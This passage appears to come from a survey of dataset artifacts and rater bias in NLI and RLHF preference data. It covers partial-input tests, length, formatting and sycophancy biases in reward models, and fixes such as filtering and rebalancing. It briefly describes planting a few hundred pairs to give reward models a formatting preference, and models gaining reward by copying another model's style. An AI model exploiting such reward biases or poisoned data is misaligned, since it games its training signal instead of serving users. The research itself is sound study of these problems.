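Votes alone can't reveal a bias that all raters share, so a developer might try a partial-input test, the kind of check that exposed the artifacts in SNLI. Researchers withhold an input that the task should require and measure how well a classifier still predicts the label. The hypothesis-only baseline does this by withholding the premise. For preference data, the equivalent is to withhold the prompt. The result is harder to interpret than in SNLI, because one answer can be better than another whatever the prompt was.

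### Why one sentence should seldom settle the label

One photo caption may entail "The young boy is crying", another may contradict it, and a third may leave it open. Entailment is a relation between two sentences, so *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) calls predicting the label from one of them an ill-defined task. If a classifier can still predict the label of new examples from the hypothesis alone, the dataset must link certain hypotheses to certain labels. Some hypotheses, such as "A square has four sides", are true whatever the premise, but they are too rare among photo captions to explain an accuracy of 67%.

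Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, state the assumption behind this reasoning exactly. In a competency problem, no single feature of the input, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label:

p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (number of labels), for every feature xᵢ and label y

Gardner and colleagues argue that in language understanding tasks, no single word should help predict the label on its own. In SNLI, every word would have to occur equally often under each of the three labels, so that only combinations of words could reveal the right one. They accept that "amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, and that a developer who only wants to sort reviews accurately should use it as a cue. But the word can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a test of whether a machine understands reviews has to control for the word's correlation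 with positive ones.

They also model how a small habit produces an artifact. Suppose a dataset with two labels meets the condition, but the person collecting it discards a proportion r of the examples that contain a certain word and have the label 0. Among the remaining examples with that word, the share labelled 1 is 1 / (2 − r). If r is one half, the share rises from 50% to 67%, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't lower it.

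A larger dataset does make slight imbalances easier to detect. For a word that occurs n times, with a share p̂ of those occurrences under one label, Gardner and colleagues calculate

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where p₀ is one third for SNLI. If 36% of a word's 10,000 occurrences fall under one label, z is about 5.7, which is significant even after a strict correction for testing 28,000 words. The same share of 100 occurrences gives a z of only 0.6. The test picks out common words with a slight leaning, such as "to" and "for" in neutral examples, which a ranking by PMI would miss.

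*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a successful partial-input test shows that a clue exists, but not that models use it when given the full input. Gardner and colleagues looked for signs that a model trained on SNLI used such clues by giving it single words. On average, the model assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when given one of the 50 words most strongly linked to that label than when given one of 50 weakly linked words. They caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

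### What a failed test leaves open

A dataset can contain artifacts even if a partial-input model scores low on it. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a version of SNLI to show this. They added one of three code words (A, C or E) to each premise and another (B, D or F) to each hypothesis. A with B meant entailment, A with D meant neutral, and A with F meant contradiction, and the other combinations followed a similar scheme. Every code word occurred with all three labels, so neither sentence's code word revealed the label by itself, but a model that saw both could get the label from them without understanding either sentence.

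The team also found a clue of this kind in the real SNLI. A classifier based on BERT reached 70.1% accuracy from the hypothesis alone. When they added just the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so it solved about 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". A person would see no contradiction between them, but captions that mention a camera often describe someone smiling at it, and similar pairs in the training data were labelled contradiction.

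### Predicting preferences without the prompt

A prompt-free scorer gives each answer y a score s(y) based on the answer alone, and predicts that raters chose the answer with the higher score. The simplest version uses length as the score, so it always picks the longer answer. Random guessing would be right half the time.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports how often the length rule agrees with the labels in three datasets and how accurately a reward model that sees the prompt predicts those labels.

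| Dataset | What decided the label | Picking the longer answer | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters' choices | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical questions | 59.6% | 70% |
| RLCD | Instructions to the model that wrote the answers | 63.1% | 80% |

The length rule alone achieves 44% to 50% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The longer answer may also be better in ways that the model detects separately, so length doesn't necessarily account for half of what the model learned.

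Length predicts the label best in RLCD, where the labels didn't come from human raters. Software produced each pair of answers by varying the instructions to a language model, for example by adding a request for unhelpful output, and recorded which answer was supposed to be better. The label came before the text, as in SNLI, so the link with length is an artifact of how the model wrote the answers, not evidence of raters' taste. People did choose between answers in WebGPT, but Singhal and colleagues note that longer answers may be more informative, so a preference for them doesn't necessarily show a bias toward length.

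A software fault can also make labels easy to predict. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes one in the code released for LoRe, an earlier method of modelling preferences. The code stored each chosen answer as a string but each rejected answer as a list, so a model could identify the chosen one from the format. Accuracy on new examples was about 98% with this fault and about 59% without it.

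Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, look for prompt-free preferences inside a trained reward model. They divide its score into two parts:

r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

The second part depends only on the answer. For a pair of answers, the prompt-free gap is the amount that, when subtracted from their score gap under each prompt that could have produced both, gives each answer an average winning probability of 50%. If two prompts are equally likely, and the first answer leads by three points under one and by one point under the other, the prompt-free gap is two points. The remaining gaps of +1 and −1 depend on the prompt.

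Mao and colleagues replaced the prompts in two training datasets with others from the same data, and the score gaps of one reward model stayed centred on their original values. They explain that each pair of answers usually appears with only one prompt, so a model can learn to predict the labels without using the prompt.

*Poolwise* (2026) reports a result that seems opposed to that of Mao and colleagues, but the two are compatible because Mao and colleagues measured the gap between two answers' scores, while *Poolwise* analysed the scores themselves. *Poolwise* found that the match between an answer and its own prompt had the largest effect on the score, 4 to 18 times that of the answer itself. If two answers to a question about bread each gain five points for being on topic, replacing the question with one about tax lowers both scores by five and leaves the gap unchanged.

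### When an answer is better whatever the prompt

Reward models trained on checks of correctness instead of raters' preferences can also do well without the prompt. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 16 solutions to each maths problem and used a reward model to select one. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% when the reward model saw the problem and 66.1% when it saw only the solutions. Accuracy without selection was 64.4%, so the reward model provided about four fifths of its small benefit even without the problem.

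Xu and colleagues conclude that these models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it answers the question. This is a weakness when a sound solution solves a different problem. But coherence does matter, since an arithmetic mistake makes a solution worse whatever the question was. A solution also usually repeats figures from the problem, so it reveals part of the question even when the question is hidden, just as a recipe for sloe gin makes it fairly obvious what the user asked for.

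The same reasoning applies to raters. Good spelling, correct grammar and internal consistency improve most answers, and a scorer can detect them without the prompt. If careful raters reward these qualities, prompt-free accuracy will be high even if none of the raters is biased. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) classes anything that depends only on the answers as an artifact that a reward model should ignore, but a model that followed this rule would ignore these qualities as well as bold text.

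Writing the apparent quality of an answer as a sum of four parts makes the problem clearer:

apparent quality = g(y) + m(x, y) + b(y) + c(x, y)

Here g is merit that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as correct grammar, and m is merit that does, such as answering the question. The terms b and c are biases, and only c depends on the prompt. A scorer that doesn't see the prompt can learn g + b, but its scores don't show how much of that sum is bias, and it can miss c altogether.

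### Biases that depend on the prompt

Agreement with the user's opinion is an example of c. Suppose half the users in a dataset write that they support a new bypass and half that they oppose it. Each user sees one answer in favour of the bypass and one against it, and raters always choose the answer that agrees with the user. Each answer wins half the time, so a prompt-free scorer can do no better than guessing, although a model that sees the prompt can predict every choice. The bias is as strong as possible, but the partial-input test fails to detect it for the same reason it failed on Feng and colleagues' code words.

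The test would do better if most users held the same opinion, or if the preferred answers began with "You're right". So it can sometimes detect biases that depend on the prompt, but a low score doesn't rule them out.

### Testing the raters

To learn whether raters are biased, researchers have to do more than predict their choices. They can change one feature of an answer and see whether the choice changes, or compare the choice with evidence about which answer is better. The table applies several tests to the two worlds from the earlier example, where the longer answer has a half-point lead because of bias in one world and merit in the other.

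| Test | World A: bias | World B: merit |
|---|---|---|
| The longer answer wins | 62% | 62% |
| Two similar raters agree on a pair | 53% | 53% |
| Raters prefer a padded copy to the original | 62% | 50% |
| An accurate outside check of quality | No difference | The longer answer is better |

The original answer and its padded copy are a counterfactual pair, two versions of an answer that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. The figures are based on the assumptions that the added length matches the length difference between answers in the dataset and that the padding doesn't change the answer's quality. Under a standard that penalizes wasted reading time, an unbiased rater would choose the padded copy less than half the time.

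Changing only one feature of an answer is hard. Hosking and colleagues' instructions for an assertive or cautious tone also changed how many claims the answers made, so the answers weren't strict counterfactual pairs. Raters may also guess the purpose of the test when they see two nearly identical answers. Researchers could avoid this by having different raters compare each version with the same third answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* uses a related method for automated judges that look for an error in a record of a task. It moves a clue but leaves the error where it was, so any change in the verdict must come from moving the clue.

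Researchers can also use verified facts, giving raters pairs in which only one answer is true and counting how often they choose the false one. Some of these choices will reflect difficult questions. A tone bias would show up if, among equally difficult questions, raters chose false answers more often when those answers sounded assertive. This works well for questions such as the right dose of a medicine, but not for the right length of an explanation. When an answer is meant to help with a task, researchers can measure how well people perform the task with each version, as Balepur and colleagues did with plans.

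Experts can judge answers that are too specialised for ordinary raters, though they may like headings and long explanations too. They provide a more useful check if they judge a narrow question, such as whether a diagnosis follows from the symptoms, and if the answers have first been rewritten in a uniform style. An expert who states only an overall preference could repeat the bias the test is meant to find.

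Asking more raters of the same kind to label the data again tests consistency. It can catch slips and show where opinion is divided, but it can't expose a bias that the new raters share with the old ones. If each rater independently chooses the longer answer with probability p, two of them agree on a pair with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

When two answers are equally good and raters have no bias, two raters agree 50% of the time. If both raters add half a point to the longer answer's score, they agree 53% of the time, and if both add two points, they agree 79% of the time. A stronger shared bias therefore makes the labels look more reliable.

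Gardner and colleagues note that adding more people to write or label examples has the same limit, because habits that come from society, common word use or the instructions don't cancel out. For SNLI, relabelling could still confirm that most labels were correct, because the checkers read both sentences and judged their relation, whatever habits had shaped the wording. But raters who compare two answers again repeat the judgment in which the bias arises.

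## How much of a reward model's bias comes from raters

Counterfactual pairs can also help trace the source of a reward model's bias. If a reward model gives padded answers high scores because raters like padding, people should also choose those answers over shorter versions. In an experiment on five features of style, people and reward models both strongly favored structured answers, but people chose long answers and answers full of jargon much less often than the models did.

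### The same pairs for people and models

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, using 100 questions for each. The length, structure and jargon questions came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion, and the vagueness questions were about research on language technology.

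GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to exaggerate one feature, such as length, and change nothing else. Rewriting can alter an answer in other small ways, so comparing the rewrite with the original could be misleading. The team therefore had GPT-4o reverse the change in a second rewrite and compared the two rewrites, since any general effects of rewriting should appear in both.

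This method doesn't guarantee that only one feature differs. In the paper's example for length, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long one also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the hormone cortisol, so it contains more information as well as more words.

Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features. The vagueness pairs needed specialist knowledge, so three of the paper's authors judged those. These three already regarded a preference for vague answers to scientific questions as a flaw, so their votes are weak evidence of what other people like.

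Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models with between 2 and 27 billion parameters, using two measures:

skew = the share of pairs in which the exaggerated version gets the higher score

miscalibration = the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's

The table gives the models' average skew and the corresponding figure for people. The last column is calculated from the published agreement rates, which leave out ties and three-way splits.

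| Exaggerated feature | Reward models chose it | People chose it | All three people agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | 40 of 95 pairs |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 14 of 89 pairs |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 29 of 91 pairs |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | 56 of 98 pairs |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | 19 of 85 pairs |

Miscalibration was lowest for structure, at about 15%, and above 50% for jargon and vagueness. These figures need a baseline. If a model chooses the exaggerated version with probability s and people choose it with probability h, and the choices are otherwise unrelated, they will disagree on this share of pairs:

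s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)

For structure, people and models both chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and the formula gives 19%. The low miscalibration therefore comes mostly from these high rates rather than from agreement about when structure helps. For jargon, the formula gives 49%, so the models' choices predicted which pairs people would judge differently no better than chance.

High miscalibration can also reflect disagreement among people. Reward models and people chose flattering answers at similar rates but disagreed on 40.6% of the sycophancy pairs. The three human judges were unanimous on only 22% of the sycophancy pairs and 16% of the length pairs. Three people choosing at random between two answers would be unanimous 25% of the time, or somewhat less if they could also vote for a tie. A two-to-one majority on these pairs is therefore a poor standard for judging a model.

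The overall human preference for shorter answers is more reliable, because it doesn't depend on the verdict for any one pair. It also seems to contradict PRISM's results, where people rated longer answers higher. Perhaps PRISM's longer answers often contained more of what people wanted, while GPT-4o was lengthening answers that were already adequate. If so, when people seem to prefer longer answers in ordinary ratings, they are partly responding to the extra information.

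Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how the difference in each feature between two answers correlated with which answer was chosen. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. They describe the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's choices as of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations, which have opposite signs. The human average also combines a liking for structure with a dislike of jargon and extra length, so it doesn't describe people's attitude to any one feature.

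### Who labelled the training data

To find out whether the models had learned these preferences from their training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, the collection used to train all four. An answer won 65.5% of the time when it was the only one in the pair with structure, and 54.4% when it was the only one with jargon. The paper describes these as human choices, but people supplied few of the collection's labels.

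Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Skywork-Reward* how they assembled the collection from public datasets. According to Skywork, the version these reward models used leaves out 4,957 of the original pairs because their text overlapped with a standard test. The remaining 77,016 pairs come from the following sources.

| Source | Pairs | Share | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 54,582 | 71% | Scores from another reward model, ArmoRM |
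| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 11% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People's ratings of helpfulness |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 9% | A rule about refusals |

Liu and colleagues list WildGuardMix as labelled by humans, but they chose the preferred answer in each pair by a rule. They preferred the refusal if the prompt was harmful and the compliant answer if it was harmless. That leaves HelpSteer2, for which people rated how helpful the answers were, and the higher-rated answer in each pair became the preferred one. A random sample of 2,500 pairs would contain about 234 from HelpSteer2, so the 65.5% could be quite different from the figure for people's own judgments.

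For Magpie, a language model wrote both the requests and the answers. ArmoRM scored five answers to each request, and the highest-scoring answer was labeled preferred and the lowest-scoring one rejected. Half of the Magpie pairs that Liu and colleagues selected are about mathematics, where step-by-step solutions may also be more likely to be correct. A preference for structure in these pairs may come from ArmoRM's bias toward structure, from the better answers being more structured, or from both.

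Automated labellers can have biases of their own. Liu and colleagues found that ArmoRM often scored answers from a small Llama model above those from much larger ones. They attributed this to a rating bias and lowered the scores of the smaller models' datasets before choosing which pairs to keep. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges, which chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. ArmoRM may have learned some of its preferences from human ratings, but we can't tell which ones from its labels.

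On the rewritten pairs, the reward models chose jargon more than twice as often as people did. People disliked jargon, but the training labels slightly favoured it, so the models may have learned from labels that most people would not have given, rather than exaggerated a human taste. Jargon may accompany expertise in ordinary answers, in which case labels favouring it could be correct even though adding jargon to a finished answer makes it worse.

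For structure, the rise from 65.5% in the training sample to 89.5% on the rewritten pairs isn't good evidence of exaggeration either, because people also chose the structured version in those pairs about 89.5% of the time. Ordinary answers differ in accuracy, detail and much else, so a structured answer often loses for other reasons. Rewriting removes most of those differences, so even a mild preference for structure can decide nearly every comparison.

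### Clues to the author and the recruitment wave

Reward models trained entirely on human choices can still learn patterns that have little to do with raters' judgment. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) looked for such patterns in 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 English-language pairs from Community Alignment, two datasets in which people chose between answers in their own conversations.

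For each dataset, they trained the same small reward model on 25 different subsets. Every pair appeared in 20 of the subsets and was held out of the other five. All the choices of any one person were kept together, so a model could not learn someone's tastes from some of their choices and apply them to held-out ones. The researchers then calculated

memorisation = average p(human choice) when the pair was in training − average p(human choice) when it was held out

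where p is the probability that the reward model gives to the answer the person chose. If a person's choice gets a probability of 0.9 when the model has trained on it and 0.4 when it has not, memorisation is 0.5. Patterns from the other pairs then point to the wrong answer, and the model has learned this pair as an exception.

To find out which pairs needed memorising, Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair by features of its answers, such as length and tone, and by what the datasets recorded about the conversation and the user. They trained a second network to predict memorisation from these features, then used a standard method for explaining predictions to estimate how much each feature contributed to each prediction.

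In PRISM, the most important feature was which language model had written each answer. The first answers in each conversation came from a pool of 21 models. The reward models were not given these models' names but could apparently recognise their styles, and they favoured much the same models as the users did. They had to memorise exceptions to this pattern, and on held-out pairs they did particularly badly when a person had rejected an answer from a generally popular model or chosen one from an unpopular model.

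Community Alignment has no such clue because one language model wrote all its answers. Facts about the user mattered more there, mainly because the reward models did badly on held-out choices by people with no education beyond secondary school. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and other users in their English or their topics. But nearly everyone in the group had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at less educated people. The researchers conclude that the models inferred a trait from these users' prompts and choices and memorised it.

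This conclusion is less certain than the one about authorship. Almost nobody else joined in the second wave, so the data can't separate the effects of recruitment and education. If less educated people want different things from a chatbot, a model that learns this has learned a real preference, though only part of the public holds it.

### Why these clues resemble inference artifacts

A model's style can become linked to winning even if no rater makes a mistake. Suppose one model in the pool is more accurate than the others and tends to open with a short summary. Careful raters will often choose its answers for their accuracy, so opening summaries will become a sign of a winning answer. A reward model can then predict many choices correctly by recognising the summary instead of checking the facts. A classifier trained on SNLI can use the word "not" as the same kind of shortcut.

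In both cases the fault is in q(x), the mix of examples. PRISM's creators chose the 21 models that wrote the answers, and a different pool would have linked different styles with winning, even with the same raters and standards. When the same model wrote both answers, the reward models could no longer use clues about which model wrote each one, and they predicted people's choices less well, even for pairs they had trained on.

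Knowing who wrote an answer gives some legitimate evidence of its quality, because a generally accurate model is more likely to be right about the next question. The word "not" gives no comparable evidence about the relation between two sentences, so the two cues are only partly alike. Still, a reward model that relies on authorship will misjudge an accurate model's occasional errors, and a weak model could gain reward by copying a stronger one's style.

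These results are associations and do not establish how the reward models reach their scores. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and 33% in Community Alignment. Verhoeven and colleagues also trained the models for three passes through the data to make memorisation easier to observe, although the models predicted held-out choices best after one pass. Reward models in ordinary use may therefore memorise less. The main findings for PRISM held in a repeat of the experiment with a model three times as large.

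### Rater bias, pair artifacts and overamplification

A reward model's preference for a feature can come from raters' judgments, from the way the pairs were assembled, or from training that exaggerates what the labels contain. These sources are hard to separate. Suppose, for example, that the longer answer wins 65% of the comparisons in a dataset. When the same raters compare an answer with a padded copy that is no better, they choose the copy 55% of the time, but the trained reward model scores the copy higher 70% of the time.

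Raters chose the padded copy 55% of the time, and their bias explains the 5 points above an even split. The longer answers in the dataset won more often than that, perhaps because a stronger model wrote many of them. The reward model's preference for padding exceeds the raters' by another 15 points. It may have correctly learned the dataset's link between length and winning but applied it to padding, where the link doesn't hold, or it may have exaggerated the link. Researchers could test this on new pairs collected in the same way as the training data. If the model predicts that the longer answer will win 65% of those pairs, it has reproduced the pattern in its training labels. A prediction of 75% would mean it has exaggerated the link.

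In Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment, reward models' preferences matched people's most closely on structure. Raters are therefore a plausible source of the models' preference for structured answers, but not a proven one, because so few of the training labels came from people. The preference also may not be a mistake, since lists can make an answer easier to use. Experiments in which assertive answers led human raters to miss errors are a clearer case of rater bias, but they don't measure how much of that bias a reward model learns.

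Length bias is harder to attribute to raters alone. Fein and colleagues found it in every reward model they tested, but its direction varied. An older model favoured long answers, while models trained on data curated to remove that preference sometimes scored short, incorrect answers above longer, correct ones. Raters who like long answers could not have caused that error directly. It seems to come from how developers selected and constructed the training pairs.

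How the pairs were built also explains the clue to authorship in PRISM and the link with length in RLCD, where the instructions given to a language model determined which answer counted as better. These patterns depend on who or what wrote the answers, and they could change if the same raters judged new answers.

Verhoeven and colleagues found that length and complexity mattered more on held-out pairs than on pairs the model had trained on, and that models had to memorise cases in which people chose the shorter or simpler answer. They call this overgeneralisation. It is weaker evidence than it appears that reward models exaggerate the bias in their labels, because a model that had learned the bias accurately would also have to memorise exceptions. If people choose the longer answer 60% of the time, such a model will still be wrong about many of the other 40% until it has trained on them.

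*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) describes an experiment that added a small number of planted pairs to 71,600 preference pairs. In each planted pair, a formatted answer beat the same answer without formatting. Pairs favouring bold text made up 0.7% of the training data, and pairs favouring lists made up 1.4%. After ordinary training, the reward model chose bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time.

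This shows that a few hundred pairs can create a strong preference, but not necessarily that the model exaggerated the preference in those pairs. The formatted answer won every planted pair, so a model that always chose the formatted answer would only have been following those labels. The other pairs may have done little to weaken that preference if their answers seldom differed in formatting alone. The danger for developers is that a pattern that looks negligible across a whole dataset can still determine how a reward model judges otherwise equal answers.

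Overamplification is clearer at the next stage, when the language model learns to produce answers that score highly. In Ferrara and colleagues' experiment with names, ordinary DPO made the smaller language model favour women's names far more strongly than the simulated raters did.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain why checking a reward model's rankings can't rule out such an effect. Doubling every score leaves the rankings unchanged, but during training it is equivalent to halving the penalty for drift. Two reward models that rank every pair the same way can therefore produce language models that use a feature to very different degrees.

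Some differences between reward models may instead come from their base models, the language models that developers start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes reward models built from different base models with identical preference data and training settings. The reward models still differed systematically in the values they favoured, and the researchers traced these differences to the base models. They studied values, not length or formatting, but the result is a reason to compare a reward model with its base model before attributing a bias to raters or the preference data.

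## What cleaning, rebalancing and new labels achieve

Developers can respond to any bias by changing the examples, the labels or the trained model. They can't tell from raters' choices alone how much of a preference is a mistake, so every remedy for preference data needs other information, such as a rule about which features should count or the judgment of someone who has checked the facts. Inference data are simpler to fix, because a developer can delete a telltale phrase without doubting the remaining labels.

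### Filtering inference data

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, searched SNLI's hypotheses for patterns of up to three words or punctuation marks, with gaps allowed, that usually came with the same label. For example, 95.9% of the hypotheses containing "A", two other words, then "outdoors" and a full stop were entailments. They deleted every training pair whose hypothesis contained any pattern above a chosen threshold. For comparison, they deleted the same number of pairs at random while keeping the same mix of labels, because a model also gets worse with less data.

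The table gives the results for ESIM, one of three neural networks they retrained. Every pattern points to the right label in the easy test examples and to a wrong label in the hard ones.

| Training pairs kept | How the rest were chosen for deletion | Full test set | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No deletion | 87.6% | 97.6% | 68.2% |
| 67.4% | At random | 86.9% | 97.3% | 67.9% |
| 67.4% | By pattern | 86.2% | 92.1% | 70.9% |
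| 43.8% | At random | 85.9% | 97.2% | 64.2% |
| 43.8% | By pattern | 83.8% | 88.2% | 68.8% |
| 4.0% | At random | 76.8% | 94.6% | 48.9% |
| 4.0% | By pattern | 65.3% | 62.5% | 53.8% |

Deleting about a third of the pairs by pattern raised accuracy on the hard examples by 2.7 points and lowered it on the full test set by 1.4 points. Random deletion would also have caused half of that drop. Some loss on the full set is expected because the test examples contain the same clues, and a model that stops using them loses points it had gained by guessing.

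The strictest filter cut the accuracy gap between easy and hard examples from 29 points to under 9, but only because accuracy on the easy ones fell sharply. Accuracy on the hard ones also fell. A better model helped more than any of these filters. RoBERTa, trained on all of SNLI, reached 75.8% on the hard examples.

Gururangan and colleagues had warned that removing easily guessed examples could discard valid inferences and create new artifacts. The filter in *HypoNLI* discards valid inferences. It removes every hypothesis beginning with "Nobody" because 99.7% of them are contradictions, so the model never learns how the word changes a sentence's meaning. New artifacts can arise if a developer deletes only the examples whose labels are easy to guess. For example, deleting entailments that contain "animal" while keeping the neutral and contradictory examples would turn the word into a clue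 against entailment.

### Borrowing answers from other prompts

Some remedies for preference data also keep the raters' verdicts and change only the examples around them. Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this for their robust reward model (RRM). The only extra information they used was which prompt each answer was written for.

Suppose raters compared two answers to a question about bread and preferred the one with bold text. RRM borrows two answers from each of two other prompts, about tax and football, say. The bread question now has six answers, which form 15 pairs. Three rules decide the labels:

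- If both answers were written for the bread question, the raters' choice stands. This covers one pair.
- If only one was, it wins. This covers eight pairs.
- If neither was, the pair is a tie. This covers six pairs.

An answer about tax that uses bold text now loses to a plain answer about bread and ties with a plain answer about football. Across the whole dataset, bold text appears about as often in losing answers as in winning ones. A reward model that favors bold text whatever the prompt will get many of the new pairs wrong, so training discourages this.

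The raters' taste can still survive, because the pair they judged keeps its label. A reward model could give every on-topic answer ten points, plus half a point if it has bold text, and give off-topic answers nothing. On-topic answers would then beat off-topic ones almost every time, and off-topic answers would tie with one another, as the rules require. Between two on-topic answers that are otherwise equal, the bold one would still win 62% of the time. If raters chose it at that rate because they like bold text, this model fits all 15 labels and keeps their full bias. Liu and colleagues offer a proof that the enlarged dataset leaves no causal path from such features to the preference, but they rely on the added pairs and overlook what a model can still learn from the original ones.

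In practice, the method reduced the influence of length. The team started with 700,000 preference pairs, in about 60% of which the longer answer had won, and added about 1.7 million pairs that were difficult for an ordinary reward model. A language model trained with the ordinary reward model wrote answers averaging 2,416 characters, while one trained with RRM averaged 1,723. The shorter answers still had a slightly higher win rate against GPT-4's, 43.3% compared with 41.1%, according to an automated judge. Without human judgments of the same answers, it is hard to tell how much of the missing text people would have wanted.

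The team also planted an artifact by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the winning answers. When reward models then picked the best of 8 or 64 candidates, RRM chose answers with this opening less often than the ordinary model did. The original labels still favoured the opening, so the added pairs can weaken a preference even where they don't contradict it directly.

On RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models score the better of two answers higher, average accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult chat questions, where accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6%. On reasoning, accuracy fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. The team suggests that artifacts matter less in mathematics and programming. The tie rule may also have contributed to the drop, since it trains the model to treat a sound solution and a faulty one as equal when both answer a different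 question from the one asked.

### Balancing length and deleting formatted pairs

A developer can target length more directly by selecting pairs so that longer answers win about half the time, or by subtracting points for every extra character. Either correction replaces the raters' standard with the developer's view that length should not count. As in the example of the two worlds, this is justified only if longer answers win because raters are biased, not because the answers are better.

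*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length, and notes that users sometimes explicitly ask for longer answers. According to Bu, Huo and colleagues in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (2025), earlier efforts to reduce length bias made reward models less accurate because they ignored the legitimate influence of length. They propose an adaptive correction, which they say reduces needless wordiness and improves the answers overall.

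Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measured the trade-off on RM-Bench, a test of reward models. The right answer is the more stylish one in the easy split and the plainer one in the hard split. The table shows the accuracy of one reward model, FsfairX, under three corrections. The overall figure includes a further split.

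| Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimating the effect of length and subtracting it | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Neutralising neurons linked to style | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the estimated effect of length gained 30 points on the hard split and lost 29 on the easy one. The corrected model had the opposite fault and did badly whenever the better answer was also the more stylish. The last row shows the team's own method, which finds neurons whose activity follows length, bold text and three other features, and holds each neuron's activity at its typical value. It avoided the trade-off for this model, but mainly because it changed very little.

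Deleting affected pairs seems more promising for formatting than for length, because every answer has a length but many have no bold text. *From Lists to Emojis* tested this on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. The researchers removed every pair in which either answer contained a list or bold text, then trained a reward model on the rest. On 200 pairs of answers that differed only in one kind of formatting, the model preferred lists 51% of the time and bold text 57.5%. The second figure is only just outside the range that chance would usually produce.

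The filtered dataset turned out to be easy to contaminate. The researchers added a few pairs in which a list beat the same answer without one:

| Planted pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for lists |
|---|---|
| None | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | 79.5% |

The smallest of these additions was about 100 pairs. A filter that misses one formatted pair in several hundred could therefore leave much of the bias in place, at least if the missed pairs are all biased in the same direction.

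Deletion also removed 57% of the training pairs when the researchers applied it to a dataset with planted pairs. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 49% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 52.5%, but accuracy on RewardBench fell by 4 to 8 points in each of four categories. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to the smaller dataset. They didn't compare their method with random deletion, as the *HypoNLI* experiment did, so the drop in accuracy may have little to do with which pairs they removed.

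They got a better result by keeping the data and splitting the reward model's score into two parts, one for quality and one for formatting. The two parts are trained together to fit the labels, with a penalty if the quality score rises or falls with the number of bold words or list items. After training, the aim is to judge answers by quality alone. This brought both preferences to within 3 points of an even split with almost no loss of accuracy. As with BA-DPO, though, a developer first has to name the feature and decide that it should not count, which would be the wrong decision for the recipe set out as a list of steps.

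### Adding pairs labelled by a rule

Developers can also write new examples, whose labels they think they already know, instead of removing old ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried this on the reward models whose preferences they had compared with people's. They took pairs of answers from the Skywork collection where neither answer showed a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it. The original winner is then labeled as better than the rewritten loser. No rater judges the new pair, so its label depends on the original verdict and the assumption that adding jargon can't turn a worse answer into a better one.

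The team retrained the reward models on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena. Averaged over the five features, the models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of test pairs. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

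Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. The models had not overvalued either feature before retraining, so weakening both preferences moved the models away from the human standard.

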